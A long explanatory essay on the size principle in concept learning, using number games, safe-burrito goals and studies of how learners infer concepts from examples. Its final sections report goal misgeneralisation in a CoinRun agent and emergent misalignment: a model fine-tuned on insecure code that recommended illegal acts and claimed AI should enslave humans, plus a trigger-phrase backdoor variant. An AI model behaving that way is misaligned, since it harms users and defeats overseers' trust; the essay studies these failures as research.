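A learner with a low θ needs more examples to settle on a concept. At θ = 0.1, ten powers of two give the same odds as four do under strong sampling. But Navarro and colleagues point out that with enough examples, every θ above zero leads to the same concept.

The mixture offers much less protection when U is very large. Suppose the hundred numbers are on cards in a box of 10,000, and the other cards show something else. With θ = 0.1, the same four examples favour powers of two by about 4,100 to 1. Someone picking cards without regard to the concept would find an even number only once in 200 tries, so four in a row suggest that the teacher was drawing from the concept. U is huge for most real tasks, because an operator could show a machine almost anything.

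Navarro and colleagues used the model to estimate θ for individual people. In their first experiment, 22 students saw a few temperatures at which a bacterium survives and judged whether it would survive at 24 others. They then saw more examples and judged again. Similar problems covered soil acidity and an animal's feeding times. When new examples left one end of the observed range unchanged, the students' ratings beyond that end fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average. But the students varied widely. On the bacterium problem, the best-fitting θ was 0.02 for one student and 0.47 for another, and on the feeding problem it was 1 for some students.

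In a second experiment, 20 people played explorers. Some read that a local guide had given them tasty fruit, which suggests strong sampling, and others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. The difference between the stories had no detectable effect on θ, perhaps because it was too subtle.

A clearer story did have an effect in Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*. People extended the bacterium's range less when scientists had picked out temperatures where it was alive than when an automatic process had tested various temperatures. Even so, going from three examples to six did not reliably narrow their guesses about a single bacterium, though adding many more examples narrowed them considerably.

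### Who chose the examples

In a second study from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people learning a word consider who chose the examples. Everyone saw one object with a new name. Then either a teacher who knew the word pointed out two more, or the learner guessed two more and heard that both were right. Either way, the learner had three examples from the same narrow subcategory. But a learner's guesses depend on what the learner already believes, not on what the word means, so two correct guesses give the learner no reason to prefer the narrower meaning.

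Adults and children both generalised more narrowly from the teacher's examples. The effect was very large among the 14 adults, with a d of 1.49, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the adult experiment four times online and once in person. All five effects were in the same direction, with d values of 0.17, 0.33, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.71, but only the last two were statistically significant. The pooled estimate from these five experiments and the two originals is 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults.

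The effect is probably real but moderate. The last and largest experiment recruited 500 people and analysed data from 347. The exclusions included 63 people who had guessed objects outside the narrow subcategory. These may have been the learners most inclined towards a broad meaning, so excluding them may have made the two groups look more alike.

Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, found a similar sensitivity in 15-month-olds, who could see how the examples were chosen. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of 16 blue and yellow balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak. The table shows how many infants squeezed the yellow ball, out of 15 to 17 in each group.

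| Balls in the box | How the blue balls came out | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | She picked three | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | She picked three | 33% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | She picked two | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | She picked one | 82% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three fell out when she shook the box | 76% |

The size principle explains the first four rows fairly well. If she draws only from the balls that squeak, three blue balls favour "blue balls squeak" over "all balls squeak" by (16/4)^3, or 64 to 1, when the box is mostly yellow. When it is mostly blue, the odds are only (16/12)^3, or 2.4 to 1. In the last row, the balls came from the whole box whether or not they squeaked, so the principle doesn't apply. The infants no longer held back in that case.

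Adults don't always follow the principle, even when someone describes strong sampling to them. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked 41 students to compare arguments such as "Lions secrete uric acid crystals, so raccoons do too" and "Lions, house cats and tigers secrete uric acid crystals, so raccoons do too." Some students read that the facts came from random pages in a section of a book that listed only animals with the property. For them, three cats should have suggested that only cats have the property, which weakens the argument about raccoons. They preferred the one-animal argument 30% of the time and the three-animal argument 43% of the time. Students who read that someone had picked animals and then checked them for the property preferred the three-animal argument 73% of the time. The description made a difference, but many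 students still treated more examples as more support.

The effect of extra examples also depends on whether people see a second category. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, showed people 4 or 12 examples of a category of simple drawings. When this was the only category, the eight extra examples made people about 13 percentage points less likely to include a drawing outside the observed range. When people also saw four examples of a second category and had to choose between the two, the extra examples made them 7 points more likely to put an in-between drawing in the first category. This widening of the first category disappeared in a later experiment when people read that a helpful teacher had chosen the extra examples.

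The burrito problem also involves examples of two categories. A machine can't infer from the labels alone whether the operator set out to show five burritos, as the size principle assumes, or picked ten objects and then labelled them. An operator who thinks like Hendrickson and colleagues' participants may not expect the machine to narrow the concept at all.

### Ten beef burritos

Suppose a quarter of all acceptable burritos contain beef, and the only shop nearby sells only beef burritos. The operator would be happy with any filling but shows the machine ten beef burritos. Under strong sampling, these ten examples favour "beef burritos" over "burritos" by 4^10, or about a million to one.

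The mixed model doesn't fix this. If U contains only burritos, the odds in favor of the wrong concept are still about 9,500 to 1 with θ = 0.5, and 14 to 1 with θ = 0.1. If U also contains the countless other things an operator could show, the odds return to nearly a million to one for both values of θ.

The mixed model treats the source of each example as independent of the others, but the shop affected all ten burritos at once. Suppose the learner allows a 5% chance that the operator could get only beef burritos. In that case, all ten would contain beef whichever concept the operator had in mind. Ten beef burritos therefore have a probability of at least 5% under the broader concept, and the odds in favour of "beef burritos" can't exceed 20 to 1, even after ten thousand examples.

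If the learner knows what was available, it can correct the size principle by counting only the members of each concept that the teacher could have shown. If every burrito in the shop is beef, "beef burritos" and "burritos" have the same members there, so the examples don't change the odds between them. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) based their model of human reasoning on this idea in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* and tested it with a story about a robot collecting rocks on another planet.

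All 225 people in that experiment saw the same small rocks, each containing a substance called plaxium. Some learned that the robot's claw could lift only small rocks. Others learned that the robot had used a camera to find rocks with plaxium. The lack of large rocks suggests that large rocks don't contain plaxium only if the robot used the camera. After two rocks, the groups were similarly willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium. After six and twelve, the camera group was clearly less willing to believe this than the claw group.

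People don't make every correction the model predicts. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues told some of the 789 participants that large rocks were rare, which should make their absence less informative when the robot used the camera. These participants rated large rocks somewhat higher, but the gap between the camera and the claw didn't shrink as predicted.

Unfortunately, after correcting for availability, ten wholesome burritos from a shop that sells only beef burritos are no longer evidence that the goal excludes poison. The shop presumably sells no poisoned burritos either, so the operator could not have shown one by accident.

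When the toxin clause starts with a low prior, even a small doubt about whether poisoned burritos were available can prevent the machine from learning the clause. In the earlier calculation, seven burritos were enough to overcome prior odds of about a million to one against it. With a 5% chance that the operator had no access to poisoned burritos, the evidence for the clause can never exceed 20 to 1, so no number of wholesome burritos is enough. The machine would still assign a 99.998% probability to a poisoned burrito counting as a success.

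A machine with general knowledge could still reason that shops don't sell poisoned burritos because nobody wants to eat them. That is a good reason to exclude poison, but it comes from knowing about people and shops, so it would be just as good after one example as after ten.

Habit can bias examples just as a shop's limited stock can. People setting a table nearly always placed the fork before the spoon, and more demonstrations from the same people would probably have made the learner more confident in the false rule that the fork must come first. A counterexample, such as one acceptable table on which the spoon was placed first, would have helped much more.

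### Copies and wrong labels

To illustrate a related problem, Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer can be. The first two beers are both Victoria Bitter, at 4.6% alcohol, and the next two are other Australian brands, at 4.6% and 4.5%. The formula for healthy cholesterol readings treats these as four independent draws, and puts the probability that beer can be as strong as 8.5% at (1 + 3.9/0.1)^−3, or 1 in 64,000. Yet Duvel, a Belgian beer, is that strong. If only two of the four beers count as independent, the probability rises to 1 in 40.

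Similarly, ten photographs of one beef burrito should count as a single example. Together they favour "beef burritos" over "burritos" by 4 to 1, but a learner that counts every photograph will calculate odds of a million to one.

Navarro and colleagues suggest approximating the mixed model by treating n examples as θn independent ones. The results can differ a lot from those of the mixed model. With θ = 0.5, the approximation counts the four powers of two as two examples and gives odds of about 70 to 1 for powers of two over even numbers, while the mixed model gives 1,200 to 1. When an engineer knows which examples are copies, counting the distinct ones is better than choosing a θ for all of them.

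A wrong label can do more damage than a copy because it can eliminate the true concept. Suppose the concept is "powers of two", and after 16, 8, 2 and 64 the teacher shows 10 by mistake. "Powers of two" doesn't contain 10, so its likelihood drops to zero and no later example can raise it. A lower θ doesn't help, because both parts of the mixture give zero probability to an example outside the concept.

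The usual remedy is to allow for errors. Suppose the learner assumes that 5% of examples are mistakes, each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. After all five examples, it still favours powers of two by about 110 to 1. But it would do the same if the concept were "even numbers" and 10 were a correct example. The teacher would have to show three even numbers that aren't powers of two, including the 10, before the learner favoured "even numbers".

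With burritos, the dangerous mistake is to label a poisoned one as good. A learner that doesn't allow for errors will then discard every concept that excludes that poison. Allowing for errors may not be enough when the toxin clause removes only a small part of the concept. In the number example, the mistake reduced the odds by a factor of 39. If leaving out the toxin clause makes the concept only 1% larger, the learner needs about 370 wholesome burritos to make up for a mistake of that size.

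### Examples chosen to teach

A good teacher doesn't pick examples at random either. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models *pedagogical sampling*, in which a teacher chooses the examples that will most increase the learner's belief in the right concept, and the learner knows that the teacher is doing this. In three experiments, people played the teacher and the learner, and the model fitted their choices well.

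Suppose a dial has settings from 1 to 10, the safe settings run from 3 to 8, and the teacher can show two of them.

1. Start with a learner who assumes random draws and gives every possible range the same prior. Shown 3 and 8, this learner gives 9 a 58% probability of being safe, because several wider ranges still fit.
2. The teacher works out which two settings would make this learner most confident of the right range. They are the two ends, 3 and 8, because fewer ranges contain both of them than any other pair of safe settings.
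3. A learner who knows that the teacher reasons this way concludes that the range is exactly 3 to 8, and gives 9 a probability of zero.

Two well-chosen examples have conveyed a range that the machine would need many random examples to learn. The machine could not infer this range from the size principle alone. It also has to know that a teacher who meant a wider range would have shown different settings.

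Children appear to draw similar conclusions. In an experiment by Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), children discovered fewer of a toy's other functions after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated one than after someone set it off by accident. A teacher who knew of other functions would probably have shown them, whereas an accidental demonstration is no evidence about whether the toy has any.

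A learner who assumes that a teacher chose the examples can also generalise more widely. People are usually more willing to believe that all mammals have a property after learning that dogs and whales have it than after learning that dogs and cats do. According to research that Hayes and colleagues describe, this effect depends on people believing that someone chose the examples to be helpful. A helpful person who wanted to convey "mammals" would choose animals as different as dogs and whales. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* notes that helpful sampling and strong sampling sometimes lead to different inferences, although many studies treat them alike. In the word-learning experiments, either assumption would lead people to generalise more narrowly from a teacher's examples, so the results don't show which assumption people made.

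The assumption causes mistakes when the person wasn't teaching. Suppose the machine watches someone use the dial and they happen to choose 5 and 6. A machine that assumes the person is teaching will be certain that 3, 4, 7 and 8 are unsafe. One that assumes random draws will give 7 a 56% probability of being safe, so it has a reason to ask. Two random draws from the six safe settings include both ends only 1 time in 18, and on average they span about three of the six.

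The computer scientists Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, who have studied this mismatch, call people *pedagogic* if they choose examples to teach and *literal* if they don't. Their analysis favours assuming that a person is literal when the machine can't tell. Suppose the person and the machine share the goal of doing the task well. A machine that assumes a literal person makes the best use of a literal person's examples, so assuming a teacher instead can't improve its results. If the person starts choosing examples to help the machine that assumes a literal person, that can't make its results worse. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person is therefore never worse, on average, than mistaking a literal person for a teacher.

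Assuming that a teacher chose the examples is especially risky when the machine also expects negative examples. An operator who wanted the toxin clause, and knew that the machine prefers shorter rules, would probably show it a poisoned burrito labelled "no". If such an operator would do this nine times in ten, the absence of a poisoned burrito cuts the odds in favour of the clause tenfold. If the shorter rule covers ten times as many things, this cancels the evidence for the clause from one wholesome burrito. But if the operator never thought of poison, its absence from the examples is no evidence that poison is acceptable.

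## What counts as size, and which boundaries the learner can draw

Even when a teacher draws examples at random from the intended concept, the learner has to know how large each concept is. In the number game it can count the numbers in each concept, but the possible burritos can't be counted. Yudkowsky allows in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that the space of all possible things may be too poorly defined to have a size. The learner therefore needs a *measure*, a rule that gives every set of things a size. Poth (2019) points out in *Conceptual Spaces, Generalisation Probabilities and Perceptual Categorisation* that the size principle's formula works with any such measure, so the designer has to choose one.

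### The same cubes measured twice

Suppose a teacher shows a machine four cubes of cheese that are the right size for a filling. All have sides between 2 and 3 cm, and two rules fit these examples.

| Rule | Size by length of side | Size by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Sides up to 3 cm | 3 cm | 27 cm³ |
| Sides from 2 to 4 cm | 2 cm | 56 cm³ |

The second rule is smaller when measured by side, and four cubes favour it by (3/2)^4, about 5 to 1. The first rule is smaller when measured by volume, and the same cubes favour it by (56/27)^4, about 19 to 1. Measuring by side treats all lengths as equally likely, while measuring by volume treats all volumes that way.

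Joseph Bertrand described this difficulty in 1889. He asked how likely a random line drawn from edge to edge of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret this as proof that relabelling the possibilities can change their probabilities. Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argues that Bertrand's question is vague and that each clear version has its own consistent answer. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that this solution fails.

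A designer can avoid much of this dispute because the teacher draws examples through a real process. Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that the probabilities for dice are unambiguous because of how people make and roll them. Similarly, if the teacher picks at random from the acceptable cubes in a shop, the shop's stock determines the probabilities. If the source offers x with probability q(x), and q(h) is the total probability of all members of concept h, then the likelihood of x under h is q(x)/q(h). Since q(x) cancels when the learner compares two concepts, the size that matters is q(h), the concept's share of what the source offers. That share is the same whether the shop lists its cubes by side or by volume.

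Every safe burrito is a burrito, so no measure can make "safe burrito" larger than "burrito". But the ratio of the larger size to the smaller can range from barely above 1 to many millions under different measures, and the strength of the evidence depends on that ratio.

Redescription can also affect the prior. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If you sort things by colour (green or blue) and by whether they are examined before the date, each word covers two of the four kinds, so a learner that counts kinds can't use size to choose between them. "Green" seems simpler, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". Likewise, the rule "wholesome if made before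 2030 and poisoned if made later" fits every burrito the machine has been shown, and only a prior can make it improbable.

### One poisoned burrito in a thousand

Suppose one burrito in 1,000 is poisoned under the chosen measure. The rule "safe burrito" then covers 99.9% of what "burrito" covers, so each safe example multiplies its odds against "burrito" by 1/0.999, or about 1.001. If the machine starts with odds of 10 to 1 for "burrito" because that rule is shorter, it needs about 2,300 safe examples before the two rules are equally probable, and about 6,900 before a poisoned burrito has only a 1% chance of counting as a success.

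If the goal were any burrito at all, 2,300 random examples would include 2.3 poisoned ones on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in ten. The only evidence for the toxin clause is that no poisoned burrito has turned up, which isn't surprising when poison is rare.

| Share of burritos that are poisoned | Factor per safe example | Safe examples needed to offset 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
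| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.000001 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.001 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.11 | 22 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A designer could arrive at the last row by counting every possible arrangement of ingredients instead of the burritos people make. If a storeroom holds 1,000 substances, 100 of them edible, and a recipe combines any five, only about one recipe in 110,000 contains nothing harmful. A single safe burrito is then more than enough to overcome odds of 10 to 1.

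This measure excludes harmless novelties just as strongly. If five example burritos use 12 ingredients between them, "made from these 12" is about 95,000 times smaller than "made from anything edible", so the five examples favour the narrower reading by about 8 × 10^24 to 1. A prior against memorising isn't enough to offset this, because there are only about 10^15 ways to choose 12 ingredients out of 100, so the machine will refuse to add a new ingredient such as mushrooms.

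The measure also does not match how a teacher chooses examples, since nobody chooses burritos by mixing random substances and throwing away the harmful results. If the teacher draws from burritos that people make, the correct measure is how often people make each kind, and poisoned ones are surely much rarer than one in 1,000.

Neither measure distinguishes harmful unusual burritos from harmless ones. A designer could make that distinction by counting each poisoned burrito a thousand times, which would raise the poisoned share from one in 1,000 to about a half. Four safe examples would then offset the 10 to 1 odds. But the designer would already have to know about the poison, and could have put that knowledge directly into the prior.

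Changing what the teacher chooses from would be better. In the experiment with squeaking balls, three blue balls were much more informative when most of the balls in the box were yellow. Similarly, a teacher could pick safe burritos from a simulated batch in which half are harmful. Each choice would then double the odds in favour of "safe burrito", and the size principle's assumption would be true. A program that varied recipes at random might include dangers that nobody had listed, although the teacher would still have to recognise them.

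Smaller concepts are not always safer, either. *Same but Different* (Poth, 2023) compares "edible" with "edible or poisonous" and argues that someone who doesn't know which is right does better to assume the larger concept. Similarly, if a teacher shows five bottles of bleach to a machine that is learning what to keep away from children, the size principle favours the more dangerous interpretation, "bleach", over "household poisons".

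Poth's remedy combines the size principle with a prior that favours broader concepts. In one version, the prior is proportional to the concept's size. The first example then only cancels the larger concept's advantage, so the preference for smaller concepts begins with the second example.

### Boundaries the learner doesn't have

A learner can narrow a concept only along boundaries it represents. If the earlier table of burritos had no toxin feature, the learner could not distinguish a wholesome burrito from a poisoned one that matched it in every other way. Every rule would include both or neither, so hypothesis averaging would give them the same probability no matter how many examples the teacher showed.

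The examples can even make matters worse. After a thousand hot, wholesome burritos in tortillas, the machine will classify any hot burrito in a tortilla as a success with full confidence, even if it contains botulinum. Telling the machine to ask for help when its confidence is low won't prevent this mistake. The most specific rule that fits the examples also loses its guarantee, because the true concept is no longer among the hypotheses.

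Adding a toxin feature is easy once someone has thought of toxins. But as Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) point out in *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, a new object has infinitely many properties that a learner could treat as features. They study how the distribution of properties among objects affects the features people learn. A learner that relied on that distribution would have little reason to form a toxin feature if none of the burritos it had seen contained toxins.

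Human perception doesn't supply the missing boundary either. In the 2019 chapter, Poth proposes measuring a concept's size in a *similarity space*, where the distance between two things reflects how different they seem to people. This has a sound basis in psychology, since people's willingness to generalise follows perceived differences more closely than physical ones. But a burrito with botulinum can look, smell and taste normal. It would then sit right beside a wholesome one in the space, so including poisoned burritos in a concept would add almost nothing to its size.

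### Boundaries that fit by accident

Giving the learner every feature it might need creates the opposite problem. Suppose it also represents 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the burrito came in foil or was made on a weekday, each true of half of all burritos. Five random burritos have a 1/16 chance of all matching on any one of these features, so on average they will match on about 62 of them by accident. Each match defines a concept half the size of the original, and the five examples favour this narrower concept by 2^5, or 32 to 1. If one burrito in 1,000 is poisoned, the same five examples favour the toxin clause by only 1.005 to 1.

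The size principle is therefore most powerful for features that divide burritos evenly, and most of those are matters of taste or chance. More examples help, since ten random burritos would agree on only about two of the 1,000 features. The designer could also set prior odds of more than 32 to 1 against each restriction, but the learner would then need about 3,500 safe burritos to adopt the toxin clause. To learn to exclude poison without also learning a rule about foil, the machine needs a prior that treats the two differently.

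If the hypothesis space is flexible enough, a hypothesis can fit the examples and nothing else, like the bare list of numbers earlier. Sanjana and Tenenbaum had to deal with this risk when they enlarged their hypothesis space. They began with a tree of ten mammals in which each of the 19 groups, from single species to all ten, was a hypothesis. The tree made the same predictions for a disease of cows and squirrels as for a disease of chimps and squirrels, although the disease of cows and squirrels seems much more likely to affect horses. So they added unions of groups, which also allowed a hypothesis to list up to three species separately.

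Their prior works as if each group had a small, independent chance φ of being in the concept. A concept containing k of the 19 groups has a prior of φ^k(1 − φ)^(19−k), so each extra group divides the prior by (1 − φ)/φ. With φ = 0.1, this is the ninefold drop used earlier.

Suppose the examples are so different that the only single group containing them is "all mammals".

- With two species, the list of just those two has (10/2)^2 = 25 times the likelihood of "all mammals" and a ninth of its prior. The list is favoured by about 2.8 to 1.
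- With three species, the list has (10/3)^3, or about 37 times, the likelihood, but only 1/81 of the prior. "All mammals" is favoured by about 2.2 to 1.

A third, different species therefore makes the learner generalise more widely. If φ were 0.5, there would be no penalty for combining groups and the learner would always choose the list, while if φ were close to 0, it would almost never combine them. Sanjana and Tenenbaum chose the value that best matched people's judgments, so people's tolerance for complicated concepts determined the tradeoff.

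They also tested the size principle on 24 people who imagined they were training to be vets. People thought horses slightly less likely to catch a disease after hearing of three infected chimps than after hearing of one. The same was true of the four other species tested this way. A rival model that compared horses with the most similar infected animal predicted no difference.

The predictions depended heavily on the tree, which came from people's similarity ratings. When Sanjana and Tenenbaum replaced it with the mammals' actual evolutionary tree, the predictions became much worse. A machine with more scientifically accurate categories could therefore be worse at working out what its teacher means.

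### A preference for small categories without random sampling

*Similarity, feature discovery, and the size principle* (Navarro and Perfors, 2010) found that a preference for small categories can arise without any assumption about how someone chose the examples. The paper starts from a model in which the similarity of two objects is the total weight of the features they share. If we treat each feature as a hypothesis, the size principle implies that a feature shared by n objects should be weighted in proportion to 1/n. Fewer animals eat peanuts than have legs, so two animals that both eat peanuts should seem more alike than two that both have legs.

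Navarro and Perfors derived the same 1/n rule by assuming that the learner's goal is to describe similarities efficiently. Such a learner looks for coherent features, meaning that the objects that have them are all very similar to each other. Small groups are more likely to be unusually coherent, for the same reason that small samples are more likely to have extreme averages. Four objects form 6 pairs and 20 objects form 190. If the similarities of the pairs varied independently, the average for a group of four would vary about 5.6 times as much as the average for a group of 20, which is close to the ratio of 5 that the 1/n rule gives. Navarro and Perfors found the predicted pattern in 11 sets of human judgments about animals and artefacts.

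People could therefore give more weight to small categories without thinking about sampling. But this derivation only explains how much a feature should count. It doesn't explain why the preference should grow exponentially with the number of examples, and that growth is what makes the size principle attractive for teaching goals. It also doesn't help with poison, because "contains no botulinum" is true of nearly all food and so would get a tiny weight.

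Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the 1/n rule more directly. They used regression to estimate the weight of each feature from people's ratings of the similarity between pairs of things and a list of each thing's features. They correlated the logarithm of each feature's weight with the logarithm of the number of things that had the feature. If the rule holds, the correlation should be −1.

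| Material | Sets | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from one large database | 15 | −0.43 | −0.64 to −0.19 |
| Words from other studies | 17 | −0.63 | −1.00 to 0.01 |
| Photographs | 5 | −0.42 | −0.48 to −0.32 |

The correlations were nearly all negative, in categories as different as professions, insects and kitchen utensils. For the photographs, the features came from a neural network that classifies images, so the pattern doesn't depend on people listing features in words.

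The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Peterson and Griffiths left out most features because the regression gave them a weight of zero. The correlation of −1.00, for fish, uses only two features, and any two points lie on a straight line. The regression may also have created part of the effect in all three rows. A feature that few objects share affects few pairs, so its estimated weight is less precise, and dropping the zero weights tends to leave overestimates. Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why the strength of the relationship varied so much, even between two similar sets of fruit.

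### Ready-made hypothesis spaces

Xu and Tenenbaum needed about 400 similarity ratings from each person to build their tree of word meanings, which would be impractical to repeat for every subject a machine might have to learn about. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2012), in *Constructing a hypothesis space from the Web for large-scale Bayesian word learning*, instead took 82,115 candidate concepts from WordNet, an online dictionary that arranges words by kind, so that "poodle" comes under "dog". They measured a concept's size by counting the entries below it that had no subdivisions of their own.

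When Abbott and colleagues repeated the dalmatian experiment with 34 people, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in the participants' average answers. It accounted for 95% in a new experiment with clothing, containers and seats. The best competing model, which compared each new object with the examples, accounted for 84% and 90%.

Jia, Abbott and colleagues extended the idea to photographs in *Visual Concept Learning*. Given five images, their program identified the objects in them with an image classifier and weighted the categories in a similar hierarchy by size. It then judged whether 20 other images belonged to the same concept. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with people, the program scored 67 and the best method without the size principle scored 57. One person's answers scored 75 against other people's. The program scored 73 when given the correct labels, so much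 of its remaining error came from the classifier. That classifier was right only 41% of the time, and today's are far more accurate.

In both systems, size depends on how finely the compilers divided each subject. If a dictionary lists a hundred breeds of dog and five breeds of goat, "dog" is twenty times the size of "goat", regardless of how many dogs and goats there are. The hierarchy also limits what the learner can exclude. No ordinary dictionary lists "poisoned burrito" as a kind of burrito, so a learner restricted to dictionary categories can't separate poisoned burritos from other burritos.

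A learner can draw much finer boundaries with ordinary phrases. Ellis's program used a language model to suggest number concepts in English, and in principle the model could also suggest "a burrito with nothing poisonous in it". But the program gives no weight to a concept that the model doesn't suggest, so a missing suggestion has the same effect as a missing feature. A current language model would probably mention poison if asked what could be wrong with a burrito, but it might not if asked only what five burritos have in common.

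The program would also need a new way to measure size. Ellis's program translates each phrase into computer code and runs it on every number from 1 to 100, which is impossible for burritos. An engineer could instead have a language model describe 10,000 burritos and count how many fit each phrase. If the model described ordinary burritos, few or none would be poisoned, and each safe example would again multiply the odds by a factor close to 1.

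## Whether trained neural networks weigh concepts by size

Some robot learners follow the size principle because engineers programmed it into them. Most machines that learn from examples today are neural networks, which have no list of candidate concepts to weigh. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called its *weights*, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data. Whether training leads a network to favor smaller concepts depends largely on what it has to predict.

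### Predicting labels or predicting examples

A classifier learns to predict an object's label, which researchers call *discriminative* learning. Its usual loss on each example is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, all labelled "yes". A classifier that accepts only powers of two, one that accepts every even number and one that accepts every number all have a loss of zero. The loss penalises concepts that contradict a label and treats all others equally, as the likelihood does under weak sampling.

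A *generative* model predicts the examples themselves. It must divide a total probability of 1 among all possible examples, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the example that appeared. If it spreads its probability evenly over a concept with |h| members, its loss is log₂ |h| bits per example.

| Concept learned | Classifier's loss on the four labels | Generative model's loss on the four numbers |
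|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 0 | 10.3 bits |
| Even numbers | 0 | 22.6 bits |
| All numbers up to 100 | 0 | 26.6 bits |

Under the generative model, the four numbers take 12.2 fewer bits to encode as powers of two than as even numbers. Each bit is a factor of two in likelihood, so the odds are 2^12.2, or about 4,800 to 1, the same as the size principle gives for these numbers.

A generative network's loss therefore rises with any probability it gives to things that never turn up. For rare things such as poisoned burritos, though, the increase is tiny, just as the size principle gives only weak evidence against including them. Memorising the examples would give the network its lowest loss, so it needs a safeguard such as a penalty on large weights.

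### A verb in an unfamiliar place

Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, compared generative and discriminative learners on an invented language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order, always correctly, and six times in the third, always as a mistake. It never appeared in the second order, and the test was whether a learner would accept it there.

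The generative learner, a Bayesian model that estimated how often each verb occurs in each order, rejected the missing sentence. Another verb in the language used the first two orders equally often. If the test verb did the same, the chance that all 18 correct sentences would use the first order would be about 1 in 262,000.

The discriminative learner used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of a sentence. The features were the verb, the word order and the combination of the two. This learner accepted the missing sentence. The test verb never appeared in the second order during training, so the weight for that combination stayed at zero. But the test verb and the second order each had a positive weight, because 18 of the 24 sentences with that verb and 27 of the 30 in that order were correct.

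Hsu and Griffiths then taught the language to 22 people. One group heard the correct sentences from an adult and the incorrect ones from a child. The other group judged each sentence and then learned whether they were right. Both groups received the same sentences and the same information about which were correct, yet the first group tended to reject the missing sentence and the second tended to accept it. *Sampling assumptions affect use of indirect negative evidence in language learning*, a later paper on the same question, calls this a contrast between strong and weak sampling.

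The logistic regression had no direct evidence about the missing sentence, but accepted it confidently because the sentence shared features with others. A neural network can fill gaps in its training data in the same way.

### What fine-tuning leaves out

Developers first train a language model generatively, to predict each next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text. When a document lists several powers of two, a network that predicts another power of two has a lower loss than one that spreads its probability over all even numbers. A language model could therefore learn to apply something like the size principle to examples in its prompt, although most of the older models that researchers tested on the number game applied it poorly.

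*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of demonstrations, each with a prompt and the desired response. The loss often covers only the response, as in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Training then minimises the sum of −log₂ P(response | prompt), which measures how well the network predicts the responses from their prompts.

This loss can narrow what a model does with a given kind of prompt. If every demonstration answers a question about car repairs with bad advice, a network that gives half its probability to good advice has one extra bit of loss per demonstration. But the loss doesn't limit how many kinds of prompt the behaviour covers. "Give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice about everything" predict the same responses to questions about cars, so they have the same loss. If the network's earlier training made the broader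 disposition 20 times as probable as the narrower one, it would still be 20 times as probable after 6,000 demonstrations.

A learner that applied the size principle to whole conversations would reach a different conclusion, because it would treat each prompt and response together as a random draw from everything the disposition covers. If one question in a hundred is about cars, each demonstration would favour the narrower disposition by 100 to 1.

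Adding the prompts to the loss would not necessarily fix this. The probability of a conversation is P(prompt) × P(response | prompt), and a network can improve the first factor without changing the second. It would learn that people often ask about cars without learning that bad advice is limited to those questions. The prompts would count as evidence about the disposition only if the network represented both as coming from the same source.

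Reinforcement learning can leave a similar gap. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training. When an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, the failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

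The argument about the loss implies that demonstrations on one kind of prompt won't stop a behaviour from spreading to other kinds, but that demonstrations on those other kinds can. It doesn't imply that the behaviour will spread.

### Insecure code and bank robbery

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning malicious or harmful, compared with none of the original model's. The Decoder reported that models trained this way recommended illegal activities and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

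*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when those questions included the phrase. So networks can learn a narrow condition when the training data includes both examples that meet it and examples that don't.

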